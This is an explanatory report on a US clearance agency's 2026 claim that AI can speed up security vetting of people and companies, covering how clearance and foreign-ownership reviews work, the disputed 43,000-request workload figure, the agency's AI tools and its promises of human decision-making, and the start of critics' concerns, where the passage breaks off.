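# The US clearance agency's claim that AI cuts security vetting from months to hours

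## The June 2026 statement and how clearance vetting works

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency, checks whether people can be trusted with government jobs and classified information for most of the US government. It also checks whether companies can be trusted with classified defense work. On June 16, 2026, DCSA official Mark Nehmer said at a conference that artificial intelligence could cut parts of this vetting from "months to hours." He described software that makes many small decisions and passes the results to a human analyst, who makes the final decision.

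### What Nehmer said

Nehmer is chief of analytics and innovation in a DCSA office called Research & Innovation for the Security Enterprise. He was speaking at the Defense One Tech Summit, a Virginia event run by the trade news site Defense One for military officials and their suppliers. According to the published agenda, he shared a half-hour panel with people from the contractor Peraton, the data company Scale AI, and OpenAI. The organizers described the session as a discussion of computing capacity, data readiness and the use of the most capable AI models in military command, and did not mention vetting.

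Nehmer's remarks reached the public through one short news story, Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026), which contains two important quotations. In the first, the reporter wrote that DCSA can use AI to reduce parts of the vetting process from "months to hours." Only the quoted phrase is Nehmer's, and "can" and "parts of" are the reporter's paraphrase.

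Nehmer also said, "We're trying to use AI exquisitely." The software would make "these little tiny decisions" and then "bring that up to a human," who would get a "package of evidence." A senior analyst could then say that "this is exactly the conclusion I will come to." That remark could mean at least two things. The analyst may work through the evidence and end up agreeing with the software, or the software may deliver a conclusion already fitted to what an analyst would have decided, which the analyst then signs. Human review would be a much stronger check in the first case.

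Defense One reported that Nehmer did not specify which AI systems the agency would use. The story also gives no example of a little tiny decision, no error rate, and no indication of which task now takes months. The one number he offered was an estimate that changes in how the Pentagon buys things will bring DCSA about 43,000 clearance requests a year. That estimate is the best clue to whose vetting he had in mind.

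The headline overstated all this. "Is taking" implies that the change is already happening, and "background checks" suggests the entire process, for people. The text describes an ability that applies to a portion of the process, and its opening line covers companies as well. Nehmer used the word "trying." The strategic plan that DCSA (2026) released in June fits the cautious version better. It sets a target for early 2027 of having at least ten AI pilots in regular use, with measurable savings in cost or time.

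A recording might settle some of this, but no recording or transcript seems to be public. The summit page that Defense One (2026) posted afterward has no video. The only other coverage, Developments Today's *Pentagon clearance agency outlines a narrower but important AI role*, is an unsigned rewrite of the first story that adds no new reporting but uses the more cautious "could." Frank Konkel, GovExec's editor-in-chief, moderated the panel and contributed to the first story, which supports the accuracy of its quotations.

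Nehmer has held this view for a long time. He used to work for the Defense Security Service, the Pentagon office that later became DCSA, as technical director for National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system for vetting people that the Pentagon is still building. In that job he told another conference that AI could speed up investigations, make up for short staffing and shrink the backlog, ExecutiveGov reported. His current proposal, that AI make very small decisions, is more modest than what he talked about then, which was algorithms watching banks, police records and social media for suspicious activity.

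### The agency behind the claim

DCSA took its present form in 2019. Until then, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the government's civilian personnel policy, handled most background checks through its National Background Investigations Bureau, while the Defense Security Service oversaw contractors that held classified material. An executive order moved the bureau to the Pentagon, where the Defense Security Service absorbed it and took the name DCSA. The bureau brought a backlog that had peaked at 725,000 cases in April 2018 and still stood at about 450,000 around the time of the merger, according to GovCIO Media's *NBIB Drastically Cuts Backlog Amid Merger with DOD*.

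Overbaugh (2026), who ran the agency as acting director last winter, told a House committee in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* that the agency was "cobbled together from disparate programs" and suffering an "identity crisis." The Pentagon had dismissed the previous leadership before he arrived. As a new manager, he had reason to be harsh about what he inherited, but outsiders had complaints too. GAO, the audit office of Congress, had asked lawmakers to require a reliable schedule and cost estimate for NBIS. A permanent director, Joseph Tonon, took over on May 11, 2026, five weeks before Nehmer's panel.

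Most of the agency's investigations are not for security clearances. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), a fact sheet, gives a total of more than 2.6 million background investigations for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. According to Overbaugh, about 1.6 million of these were Special Agreement Checks, which quickly verify a person's criminal history, and another 423,300 concerned suitability for a government job. Secret clearances accounted for 426,400 and Top Secret clearances for 142,800, or under 6 percent of the total. Even so, DCSA says it makes 85 percent of the government's national security clearance decisions.

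The agency applies vetting rules that others set. The director of national intelligence sets policy for people in national security positions, and the director of OPM sets it for everyone else. Both sit on the Performance Accountability Council, an interagency body that has run a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 since 2018. Much of the automation described below comes from that reform and is unrelated to Nehmer's remarks.

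### How a person gets a clearance

Personnel vetting covers the checks used to decide whether a person can be trusted with a government job or classified information. Ruth Alder, a hypothetical applicant, is an engineer whom a defense contractor wants for a Top Secret radar project.

The process starts before anyone has heard of Ruth, when a government agency rates the job by how much harm someone in it could do. On the scale in *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, a person in a typical Secret-level job could cause "significant or serious damage" to national security, and a person in Ruth's could cause damage that is "exceptionally grave." The rating determines how deep the investigation goes. There have been five levels of investigation, called tiers, and the reform is cutting them to three. Ruth's job belongs in the highest tier under either system.

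The contractor then offers her the job on condition that she passes. She could not have gotten a clearance beforehand, because an applicant needs a sponsoring agency and a position that requires classified access. She must also be a US citizen.

Next she gives fingerprints and fills in a long electronic questionnaire about where she has lived, worked and traveled, and whom she is close to. In *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide from the research organization RAND, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) warn that leaving something out can itself lead to a refusal. They also say the government expects applicants to answer in their own words and not rely on AI tools, though Nehmer plans to use AI on the agency's side of the process. If the form is incomplete or the fingerprints are missing, DCSA sends the package back, as it did with about 3 percent of submissions in the spring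 of 2026.

Ruth may be able to start work before the full investigation is finished. The preliminary determination for a clearance, usually called an interim clearance, is based on a quick check of the few sources most likely to reveal problems. DCSA completed about 91,200 of these for contractors' employees in fiscal 2025. Software is already taking over part of this step. Overbaugh told Congress that DCSA was expanding interim clearances at the Secret level through "automated business rules." A business rule is a condition written in advance, such as "no criminal record found," that a computer can apply without AI. That expansion would not cover Ruth, whose clearance is one level higher.

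The background investigation comes next. Investigators collect records and compare them with what Ruth wrote, follow up on gaps and contradictions, and interview her and people who know her well. DCSA wants video interviews to become the default. Investigators put everything they find in a report of investigation, including facts in her favor. If Ruth once fell behind on her debts and then paid them off, the report should include both facts. The investigator doesn't decide the outcome, and Walsh and colleagues tell nervous applicants that the interview is not something a person passes or fails.

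An adjudicator, a trained official who took no part in the investigation, makes the decision. In adjudication, this official weighs the report against 13 published guidelines, on matters from foreign influence to drug use, and grants or refuses eligibility. For Ruth, who works for a defense contractor, the adjudicator is a DCSA employee. At many other agencies, DCSA only investigates, and the agency's own adjudicators decide. Applicants can contest a refusal.

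A service called eVetting "automates the adjudication of less complex cases," so agencies don't have to review them manually, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). By mid-2026, 39 agencies were using it, out of a target of 68. Overbaugh also described plans for eligible people to move automatically to a trust determination for certain public trust jobs, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets. Yet DCSA promised in its June plan that "people will own every trust decision." That promise is consistent with the automation only if "owning" a decision includes approving a rule that a computer then applies.

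If the adjudicator finds in Ruth's favor, she becomes eligible for access to classified material but does not yet have it. She gets access only after her sponsor confirms that the job requires it and she signs a nondisclosure agreement.

Vetting continues for as long as someone keeps the job. In the old system, investigators repeated much of the work every several years. Continuous vetting replaces those reinvestigations with automated checks of government and public records, which, as GAO describes it, produce alerts that prompt further investigation. At the end of June 2026, two weeks after Nehmer's panel, DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. About 4.18 million people were under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025. A person still has to check the alerts, because an arrest record may belong to someone with the same name, or the charge may have been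 dropped. This adds work, and the Performance Accountability Council listed follow-up on alerts among the reasons DCSA's number of open investigations grew that spring.

### How a company gets a clearance

A facility clearance is a decision that a company, rather than a person, may have access to classified information. Despite its name, it mostly concerns the business and only partly the building. DCSA oversees more than 10,000 companies and 12,500 facilities under this program, according to its new director's official biography, *Joseph M. Tonon* (2026).

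The main concern is foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which is the power of a foreign interest to direct or affect a company in ways that could harm national security. FOCI can exist without any wrongdoing, because an honest company may have a lender or shareholder abroad who could pressure it.

Tern Systems, an invented company, has forty employees and makes navigation software for drones. A venture fund in Luxembourg owns a fifth of its shares and has a seat on the board.

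Like Ruth, Tern can't apply for a clearance itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it by showing DCSA that it needs Tern for work involving classified information. DCSA then accepts or rejects the request. Young firms have trouble finding a sponsor unless they already have classified work, which is hard to win without a clearance. In September 2026, officials at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, unveiled a plan for a new kind of contract that would speed up clearances for startups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*).

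Once it has a sponsor, Tern sends DCSA its incorporation papers, a list of its owners and officers, and the SF 328, the form on which a company discloses its foreign interests. Its questions cover foreign shareholders, directors who are not US citizens, foreign debts, agreements with foreign parties and income from abroad. Tern has to declare the Luxembourg fund and the fund's board seat, and one of Tern's officers certifies the answers. At this stage, DCSA has only the information that Tern knows about itself and is willing to disclose.

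Its analysts then test that. They can learn little about whose money is in a fund from the fact that it is based in Luxembourg, so they look for who invested in it, who manages it, and what the shareholder agreement allows it to do, including whether it can block a sale of the company or demand to see technical data. The answers are scattered over corporate registers, financial filings and loan agreements, some of them in other languages, and misreading a single name can lead an analyst to trace the wrong owners. Nehmer's phrase about little tiny decisions would suit this work, but his quoted remarks don't tie it to any particular step.

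After tracing the ownership to establish what power a foreign investor has, DCSA must judge how much that power matters, which is the risk finding. Federal rules direct it to consider, among other things, the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, the sensitivity of the information the company would handle, the company's record of obeying US law, and whether a foreign government backs the investor. The same one-fifth stake could therefore be a much more serious risk for one contract than for another.

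If the risk is real but manageable, DCSA requires mitigation, meaning measures that limit the foreign owner's influence. They get heavier as the owner's power grows:

- Where a foreign investor holds a minority stake with no right to a board seat, a formal resolution by the board, shutting the investor out of classified matters, may be enough.
- Where the investor has a seat but no control, as with Tern, the usual instrument is a security control agreement. The company adds an outside director, a cleared US citizen with no earlier ties to the firm or the investor, and directors who hold clearances form a committee to oversee security.
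- Where the foreign owner does control the company, it may have to accept a stricter version of that agreement, or hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens and keep little more than the financial benefit.

Tern and the fund negotiate the terms with the government, and Tern gets no clearance until an acceptable arrangement is in place. The owners can refuse. The fund might prefer to sell its shares, or Tern might decide that one classified contract isn't worth an extra director and a new committee.

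Meanwhile, Tern's chief executive and security officer go through much the same personnel vetting as Ruth, because a company can't hold a higher clearance than the people who run it. A slow investigation of one executive can therefore delay a company's clearance even when its ownership raises no questions.

Once cleared, Tern must tell DCSA when its ownership, debts or leadership change, and a new investor can lead the agency to reopen the whole analysis. DCSA now handles this work through what it described in its June plan as "fragmented legacy workflows." It is building a replacement called NI2, for both facility clearances and FOCI reviews, and intends to have it fully running by the end of September 2027. DCSA lists AI among the technologies the new system will use. More companies are also set to go through the analysis, because Section 847, a US law from 2019, extends FOCI review to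 many firms that do only unclassified defense work and have contracts above $5 million.

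## Whether the claim is about people or companies

Nehmer's estimate of 43,000 clearance requests a year is puzzling if the requests concern people, because DCSA already handles far more than that, and an official making the case for AI in personnel vetting could have cited a much larger number. In *Personnel Vetting*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Czyz (2026) put the agency's background investigations at around 2 million a year, or 95 percent of the government's total. DCSA's own total for fiscal 2025 was higher still. Secret and Top Secret investigations alone came to about 569,000 that year, and 43,000 would be less than 8 percent of them. It is also less than half the number of interim clearances the agency completed for contractors' employees.

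DCSA had already published the number 43,000 as a count of companies. In 2024 its Office of Counterintelligence, which looks for foreign intelligence threats behind a company's owners, produced a leaflet on "expanding the FOCI mission." In it, DCSA compared its workload at the time, 2,500 companies, with the 43,000 it expected to process in 2025 and 2026, about 17 times as many. The counterintelligence office would review roughly a tenth of them, 4,300 a year instead of a little over 200, and would have 12 days for each review instead of 25. DCSA attributed the growth to a new duty to vet companies before they win Pentagon contracts worth more than $5 million. DCSA didn't specify in the leaflet that the 43,000 is a yearly figure, as Nehmer's is, but the law firm Pillsbury, describing the same expansion, wrote of growth from about 2,000 companies to more than 40,000 annually.

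So Nehmer was very probably talking about companies when he gave the number, but this is an inference. Defense One did not quote him on whose requests they were, and "clearance requests" is the reporter's phrase. If the inference is right, the phrase is misleading, since many of these companies would be doing unclassified work and would not be asking for a clearance.

His mention of a "senior analyst" also suggests, though more weakly, that the claim is about companies. At DCSA, analysts trace who owns a company, while the officials who decide about people are called adjudicators.

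### Why people may still be part of it

The workload figure and the time saving are separate claims, and only the workload figure matches DCSA's forecasts for companies. The "months to hours" remark could apply to both kinds of vetting. Defense One's reporter began the story by writing that the agency wants to speed up reviews "for people and companies," and may have heard more from Nehmer than the story quotes.

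Personnel vetting also has plenty of work that would suit software making very small decisions, most obviously continuous vetting. According to Czyz, the number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025.

Even if DCSA plans to use AI for both people and companies, the time saved may differ. Tracing a shareholder mostly means finding and reading documents, while a Top Secret investigation also requires interviews. Ruth Alder, the hypothetical engineer, therefore has less reason than a company like Tern Systems to expect an answer in hours.

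### What Section 847 would require

Until now, a company could do sensitive but unclassified work for the Pentagon without the systematic review of foreign ownership that a facility clearance requires. Congress moved to close that gap in 2019 with Section 847. A later law, Section 819, required companies to control foreign risks throughout a contract.

The Pentagon took until May 2024 to issue its internal procedures, DoD Instruction 5205.87. It did not propose the contract clauses that would bind companies until May 7, 2026, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The law firm Covington noted that the Pentagon did not explain how the instruction and the proposed rule fit together. The firm wrote that the two may be meant to work together, with the rule setting companies' obligations and the instruction governing how officials carry out the reviews.

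On that reading, suppose Tern, the fictional drone software firm with an investor in Luxembourg, bids on an $8 million contract to write unclassified navigation software to the Pentagon's specifications.

The rule would cover Tern because of the size of its contract, whether or not Tern has a clearance. It would apply to any existing or prospective contractor on a Pentagon contract above $5 million, and to subcontractors at any level whose own subcontracts exceed that amount. Tern would normally be exempt if it were selling an ordinary commercial product.

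Before bidding, Tern would have to file its SF 328 through the National Industrial Security System (NISS), the online system DCSA now uses to oversee contractors. It would also have to give contact details for its foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is whoever ultimately owns or controls a business, even through other companies, so naming the Luxembourg fund might not be enough. By bidding, Tern would vouch that all this information was current, accurate and complete.

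The Pentagon expects that last check to take about 10 minutes, but filling in the form can take much longer. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a complaint about the form. Jane Dinkel, speaking for industry at the March meeting, said that Question 11, on agreements with foreign persons, was so broad that companies needed months of internal coordination to answer it. Dinkel said much of that effort went into commercial arrangements that had no bearing on security.

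The Pentagon office buying the software would tell DCSA which bidders it was seriously considering. DCSA would then have 25 business days, or five weeks, to deliver either a risk indicator report or a full FOCI assessment. The simpler risk indicator report states whether DCSA found warning signs and gives some background on the company and its key people. The full assessment identifies every warning sign, supports the analysis with references and notes, and states whether the foreign interest endangers national security. The full assessment closely resembles the "package of evidence" in Nehmer's remarks. DCSA would propose mitigation with either document.

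The five-week limit appears in the instruction but not in the proposed rule. Covington asked what bidders or contracting officers could do if DCSA ran late, and whether the award would have to wait.

DCSA might not make the final decision on Tern, either. Under the proposed rule, the office that needs the software would determine, with DCSA's input, whether the fund posed a risk that Tern could mitigate. According to JD Supra's *Preparing for DoD’s Upcoming DFARS Rule on Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Vetting*, the contracting officer, who is responsible for the contract, makes the final decision on whether mitigation is necessary. Covington found the division of authority unclear and worried that different parts of the Pentagon would treat similar companies differently. A DCSA analyst who approved an AI-assisted package on Tern might be making a recommendation to another official, rather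 than the final decision that Nehmer's account suggests.

If the risk was manageable, Tern would have to agree to mitigation when it received the contract and put the measures in place within 90 calendar days. A subcontractor would agree before starting work and have 90 days from then. The Pentagon has not said what the measures would be. For cleared companies they can include outside directors, a heavy demand on a small firm with no access to secrets. Pillsbury expected DCSA to be less strict with uncleared companies. But King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts* describes a trend toward requiring mitigation even where foreigners have influence without effective ownership or control, and King & Spalding expected the trend to continue under Section 847.

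The process would continue after Tern won the contract. Contracting officers could modify or extend the contract only if NISS still listed Tern as "eligible." Tern would have three business days to report a change of ownership that might put it under foreign influence, and it would have to confirm that any subcontractor above the $5 million threshold was eligible before hiring it. DCSA would also review companies with mitigation measures every year. One company could therefore create work for the agency several times over the life of a contract.

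### How many companies, and when

The Pentagon estimated in the Federal Register notice that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. That is close enough to DCSA's 43,000 to suggest both numbers describe the same expansion, but the estimate is rough.

The Pentagon's estimate starts from 3,774, the average number of different companies that won awards above $5 million in fiscal years 2022 through 2024, excluding purely commercial awards. The Pentagon assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per company, then multiplied the three numbers. The result counts only subcontractors and omits the roughly 7,500 bidders. It also includes five subcontractors for each losing bidder, although in the notice that figure applies to companies that win. Counting all the bidders, but subcontractors only for the winners, would give about 26,400. In another calculation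 in the same notice, the Pentagon used 18,870 as the total number of affected contractors.

The number of affected companies also differs from the number of cases per year, because some companies would bid only once, while others would file updates or go through further checks when the Pentagon extended their contracts. The Pentagon assumed that about 9,400 contractors would need to update their disclosures, but acknowledged that it did not know the actual number. Nehmer's 43,000 is best taken as a planning figure for a program that has not fully started.

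The comment period on the proposed rule was still open when he spoke. It closed on July 6 with 36 comments on the government's website. Contract lawyers and industry groups warned that the rule could delay purchases and that the exemption for commercial contractors was unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner* reports that some early commenters also considered the 90-day mitigation window unrealistic given how long DCSA's reviews already take.

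DCSA expected the new contract rules by October 1, 2026, according to its June newsletter, as quoted in ISI's *FOCI Expansion Rule* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells compliance help to contractors. The rule was still a proposal on August 4, when the legal news site National Law Review published *Washington Tightens Scrutiny of Foreign Investment, Ownership, Control, and Influence* (2026). No final rule appears to have come out by early December, and there is no announced effective date. The jump to 43,000 companies that DCSA had forecast for 2025 and 2026 therefore still depends on a rule the Pentagon hasn't finished.

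### The link to commercial buying

Defense One's explanation for the 43,000 requests does not fit the Section 847 explanation. It attributed them to a recent overhaul of Pentagon purchasing, approved by Congress, that encourages officials to favor commercial goods and services. But the proposed rule exempts commercial contracts unless a senior official decides that a particular one poses a risk. If the overhaul led the Pentagon to buy more off-the-shelf products and fewer custom-made ones, the number of companies needing review could fall. The overhaul also came too late to explain the figure, because DCSA was already forecasting 43,000 companies in 2024.

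A surge of commercial firms seeking ordinary facility clearances would not explain 43,000 new requests a year. DCSA oversees only a little over 10,000 cleared companies, so each year's requests would be several times the number of companies already cleared.

Nehmer or the reporter may have confused two reforms. DCSA's web page *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847* describes the new vetting process as "acquisition reform" and a way to "encourage new companies to join the growing defense ecosystem." Someone who heard a DCSA official use that language at a technology conference could easily have thought it referred to the newer and better-known overhaul.

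The commercial exemption may also turn out to be narrow. The senior official could remove the exemption for any commercial contract above $5 million that involved sensitive data, systems or processes, and the Pentagon has neither defined those terms nor said who the official will be. Covington thought this could affect many commercial technology companies. In its Federal Register notice, the Pentagon argued that the risk comes from who owns a company, not necessarily from what it sells, and that exempting all commercial contracts would undermine the purpose of the law. If the exemption is narrow, the purchasing overhaul could give DCSA more companies to review than the Pentagon estimated, because the estimate assumes that purely commercial awards stay exempt. A mix-up is still the likelier explanation, since it would account for Nehmer giving the same number that DCSA had published two years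 earlier.

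## The agency's case: AI prepares the evidence and people decide

DCSA's argument for AI is spread across its documents and its officials' remarks. The agency expects many more companies than its analysts can check by hand. Much of the checking is finding and reading documents, which software can do quickly. If a person still weighs what the software finds, DCSA can work faster without leaving the important judgments to software.

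### More companies than analysts

In the leaflet with the 43,000-company forecast, DCSA also predicted that its Office of Counterintelligence would grow from 10 analysts to 80, counting contractors. If 10 analysts do a little over 200 reviews a year, each does about 20. If 80 analysts do 4,300, each does about 54, nearly three times as many, with about half the time allowed for each review.

In a working year of 250 days, that means each analyst finishes a review every four or five days instead of every twelve or thirteen. At the old pace, 80 analysts would complete 1,600 reviews a year. Completing 4,300 would take 215 analysts, so even after growing eightfold, the office would be 135 people short unless the work changed.

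DCSA did not mention AI in the leaflet, and the work could change in ways that don't involve AI. Many of the new companies would not handle classified material, and the Pentagon's procedures allow a brief risk indicator report in place of a full assessment. Some of the rise from 20 reviews to 54 may be because the reviews are easier.

But the staffing forecast leaves out most of the companies. If the counterintelligence office reviews 4,300, other DCSA staff have to deal with the remaining 38,700. Someone also has to sort all 43,000 into those two groups, or about 170 every working day.

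DCSA has had trouble getting more staff. It told the Pentagon in 2023 that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Its recommended option would have added 436 inspectors, computer security specialists and managers. Two years later the Pentagon office in charge of intelligence and security had adopted none of DCSA's proposals, and officials from that office told GAO that DCSA had not supplied enough data to justify them. DCSA did add 76 industrial security staff in fiscal 2025, including 42 at headquarters, partly to vet more companies. Industrial security has always been a small part of the agency. In 2023 DCSA spent about $103 million on it, and more than ten times as much on vetting people.

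Waiting can also harm security. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year they put off inspecting a cleared facility, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more security vulnerabilities. The figure comes from inspections of companies that already hold clearances, so it doesn't measure the harm from a slow ownership review. But it supports the agency's general point that a slow process isn't necessarily a careful one.

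The large increase in companies that Section 847 would bring has not yet happened. In the National Archives' *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), DCSA policy adviser Allyson Renzella said the agency had only 350 to 360 facility clearance cases open. Waiting times for those cases were already falling, so the argument from demand depends on a forecast of more cases.

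The argument from demand is weaker still for vetting people. DCSA's chief data and AI officer, Wallace Coggins, said in 2025 that the agency performs about 10,000 background investigations a day and that AI could help by "automating routine tasks," as Shinego reported in *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security*. But more than half of DCSA's investigations are quick criminal-history checks. The backlog has also shrunk. Overbaugh told Congress that open initial investigations fell 65 percent from the start of 2025 to January 2026, to about 100,000, the lowest ever. The clearest growth in vetting people is in continuous vetting alerts.

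### What the small decisions could be

DCSA hasn't published a list of the little tiny decisions Nehmer had in mind, so the example below is a reconstruction. It uses Tern Systems, the invented drone software firm partly owned by a Luxembourg fund, and assumes that the AI would work on tracing ownership.

Tern sends in its SF 328, a list of its officers and a scanned copy of its shareholder agreement. The software turns the scanned pages into text and sorts the documents by type. In the agreement it finds one clause that gives the fund a seat on Tern's board and another that entitles the fund to "technical reports." It labels the first as control and the second as access to technology. An analyst could check either label by reading the clause.

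The software next has to identify the fund's representative, whom Tern's form lists as M. Lindqvist. The Luxembourg company register has both a Maria Lindqvist and a Martin Lindqvist, who are directors of different firms. The software compares their addresses and other positions with the information Tern supplied, and picks Martin.

The software then traces where the fund's money came from. The fund's annual report shows that an investment company in a third country provided 30 percent of its capital, and that country's register shows that its government owns the investment company. Because the fund holds 20 percent of Tern, the foreign government has an indirect financial interest of 6 percent (30 percent of 20 percent). The government could have more influence than that if the investment company has the right to choose who sits on Tern's board for the fund, so the software also searches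 the fund's agreements for such rights.

DCSA's analysts have set the software to flag any investor owned by a foreign government and any right to see technical data. Tern's case triggers both flags. Tern did not mention a foreign government on its SF 328, perhaps because nobody at the company knew about one, and the software marks the discrepancy.

The last step is to put together the evidence package, which shows the page or register entry each finding came from. The package also lists what the software failed to find, such as the owners of the rest of the fund. Ideally, it lists the matches the software rejected too, including Maria Lindqvist.

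The senior analyst then takes over. "Technical reports" could mean sales summaries or source code, so the analyst may have to call Tern and ask. The analyst also has to judge whether the foreign government would use its position to get at navigation software for drones. No register records that, though any classified intelligence the agency holds can help. The analyst then decides what mitigation to propose.

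This division of work uses the strengths of both the software and the analyst. Most of the small decisions have an answer that somebody can look up. The software can run the same search on every company and repeat it when the fund changes hands. The analyst can then spend time on the question of risk instead of the days that the register might otherwise have taken. But this only works if the package links to its sources. If it contained only the finding that Tern has a state-backed investor, the analyst would have to take it on trust or repeat the tracing.

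### The tools DCSA is known to have

The known software most similar to this imagined tool is a prototype that five students at Michigan Technological University built with DCSA over two semesters. Driskell (2025), in *DCSA and MTU students partner to develop AI tool advancing national security*, an article on the agency's website, wrote that the prototype scans publicly available corporate documents, pulls out details about key personnel and reports connections that may deserve a closer look. Users can define what counts as a concern, such as ties to a particular country or a sensitive position in the company, and change the definition later.

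In tests the prototype was 98.9 percent accurate at scanning documents and turning them into text, and 98.3 percent accurate at extracting and classifying information. It could generate a report within two seconds.

Those results are encouraging for the first steps in Tern's case. They measure whether the software copied and labeled a document's contents correctly, for example by recording that Martin Lindqvist is a director, but not whether it flagged the right connections or how many it missed. If DCSA counted errors item by item, 98.3 percent means about 17 mistakes per thousand, but Driskell did not report how the agency counted, how many documents it used or how difficult they were. The two seconds cover only the writing of the report. Collecting the documents and checking the result would take longer, and some of the most useful papers, such as a private shareholder agreement, are not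 public. DCSA does not appear to have announced that the prototype went into service. A newer tool would probably do better.

Another tool, Safeguard, helps DCSA decide which cleared facilities to inspect first by combining 17 risk indicators into a score for each one. GAO did not list the indicators, but it described DCSA's separate yearly guidance on which inspections to bring forward. Warning signs in that guidance include a Secret-level facility that has gone more than three years without a review, and technology that foreign adversaries are known to want. The order matters because DCSA oversees more than 12,500 facilities and completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal 2025.

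GAO called Safeguard a "decision support tool" and did not describe it as AI. A fixed formula could produce its scores. Safeguard is still useful evidence for DCSA's case, because it shows that the agency already uses a computed score to direct its staff's attention while people carry out the review. But Safeguard ranks companies that already have a clearance, and a low score means a later inspection. A similar score would have much more influence over the outcome if DCSA used it to sort 43,000 companies before they win contracts.

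In nine of the 12 focus groups GAO held with DCSA's regional staff, participants said the agency could improve its analytic tools, for instance with more automation. GAO also found that DCSA had not continuously involved these users in developing its new industrial security system. Without that involvement, engineers may design evidence packages that don't suit the people who have to rely on them.

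On the people side, the most detailed account concerns insider threats, meaning people with approved access who might misuse it or turn violent. James Shappell, who directs DCSA's center for analyzing such threats, described the work at a webinar covered by the trade news site MeriTalk. DCSA is combining its scattered data and matching it to methods of "structured professional judgment," in which a trained assessor works through researched warning signs before reaching a view. These methods include WAVR-21, for workplace violence, and TRAP-18, for terrorist radicalization. The matching would show where DCSA lacks information and bring worrying cases to an analyst sooner.

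Shappell's plan has a sounder basis than a general search for suspicious behavior because researchers had already studied the warning signs. But their research concerned trained people applying the methods, so it doesn't establish that software can recognize the same signs in personnel records. Shappell himself said that AI tools "are only as good as the people who train and implement them."

Few details are public about the agency's other uses of AI. Wells reported for the employment site ClearanceJobs that David Cattler, a former DCSA director, said AI was helping the agency look for anomalies, check the quality of its work and coach new adjudicators. Some years ago the software company C3 AI announced that DCSA had chosen its platform to speed up clearances, according to Help Net Security's *DCSA selects C3 AI to improve security clearance processing*. No results from that purchase seem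 to be public.

### What the agency has promised

DCSA's June Strategic Execution Plan divides the work between people and technology as Nehmer does. It promises that "people will own every trust decision" and calls for "high-quality, human-derived decisions," while technology will "sharpen and accelerate the work."

But the promise appears only in the part of the plan about vetting people, and it is already hard to reconcile with the automated adjudication of simpler cases. In the part about companies, DCSA wrote that AI and "intelligent automation" would help power NI2, its new system for company vetting, and make reviews faster, with the depth of each review depending on the risk. The plan's overall goal is to inform senior leaders "so that they can make risk-informed decisions" about both people and companies, which implies that people make some of the decisions, but not necessarily all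 of them. If Nehmer was talking mainly about companies, his remark about a senior analyst is a firmer assurance than anything in the plan.

The deadline for the plan's ten AI pilots is the second quarter of fiscal 2027, which ends in March. DCSA required them to save money or time but set no target for accuracy, so a pilot could meet the goal even if nobody measured its mistakes. The plan does include automated audit trails to track whether the agency follows law, policy and its own procedures. These would help DCSA's case considerably if they also recorded what the software found and what the analyst changed, but the plan isn't that detailed. Another planned tool would scan for missing documents and overdue reviews, which ordinary software might do just as well.

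DCSA promised to report its progress openly, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have published a list of the pilots or a count of how many were in regular use. The best sign of progress came in September, when its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, described a faster process for startups that need a facility clearance. Vincent reported Moore as saying that DCSA was using AI and automation to prioritize, review and triage cases, and that these companies were getting their clearances five to six times faster.

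The improvement is large, and it applies to companies, where the agency's case is strongest. Moore credited it mainly to handling the facility, personnel and infrastructure requirements at the same time instead of one after another, with technology applied "on top." Doing the steps together shortens the wait even if no single step gets faster. Moore gave no separate figure for AI, and the process covers a select group of startups that the Pentagon particularly wants.

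The other disclosure since June concerns the polygraph, or lie detector. Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that, as of July, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. The article drew on declassified slides and earlier official statements. When Defense News asked about criticism of these tools, DCSA replied that its current polygraph research uses no generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and does not analyze voices or fleeting facial expressions. It added that the Pentagon would monitor such methods for possible later use.

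Sternstein reported that researchers had been developing models to search speech and writing for patterns of deception, which DCSA did not address in the slides. Such models would fit poorly with the agency's argument. An analyst who doubts that a Luxembourg fund has a state-owned investor can check the register, but would have no similar record for checking a software finding that someone sounded deceptive.

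## The critics' case: automated vetting misreads context

The main critics of automated vetting worry that an accurate record can still mislead, because its meaning depends on when and why something happened. They were not responding to Nehmer, and several want software to do some of the work. The clearest example of the problem comes from universities, where the Pentagon wants software to help check professors for ties to China.

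### Screening professors for ties to China

The Pentagon funds a lot of university research that scientists are free to publish, and its officials are supposed to check what those scientists disclose about their other funders and employers. The Pentagon's watchdog found serious gaps in that checking in *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025), a classified study later released with redactions. Two people were overseeing about 27,000 research awards, and the Pentagon had not asked for more staff, according to *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026).

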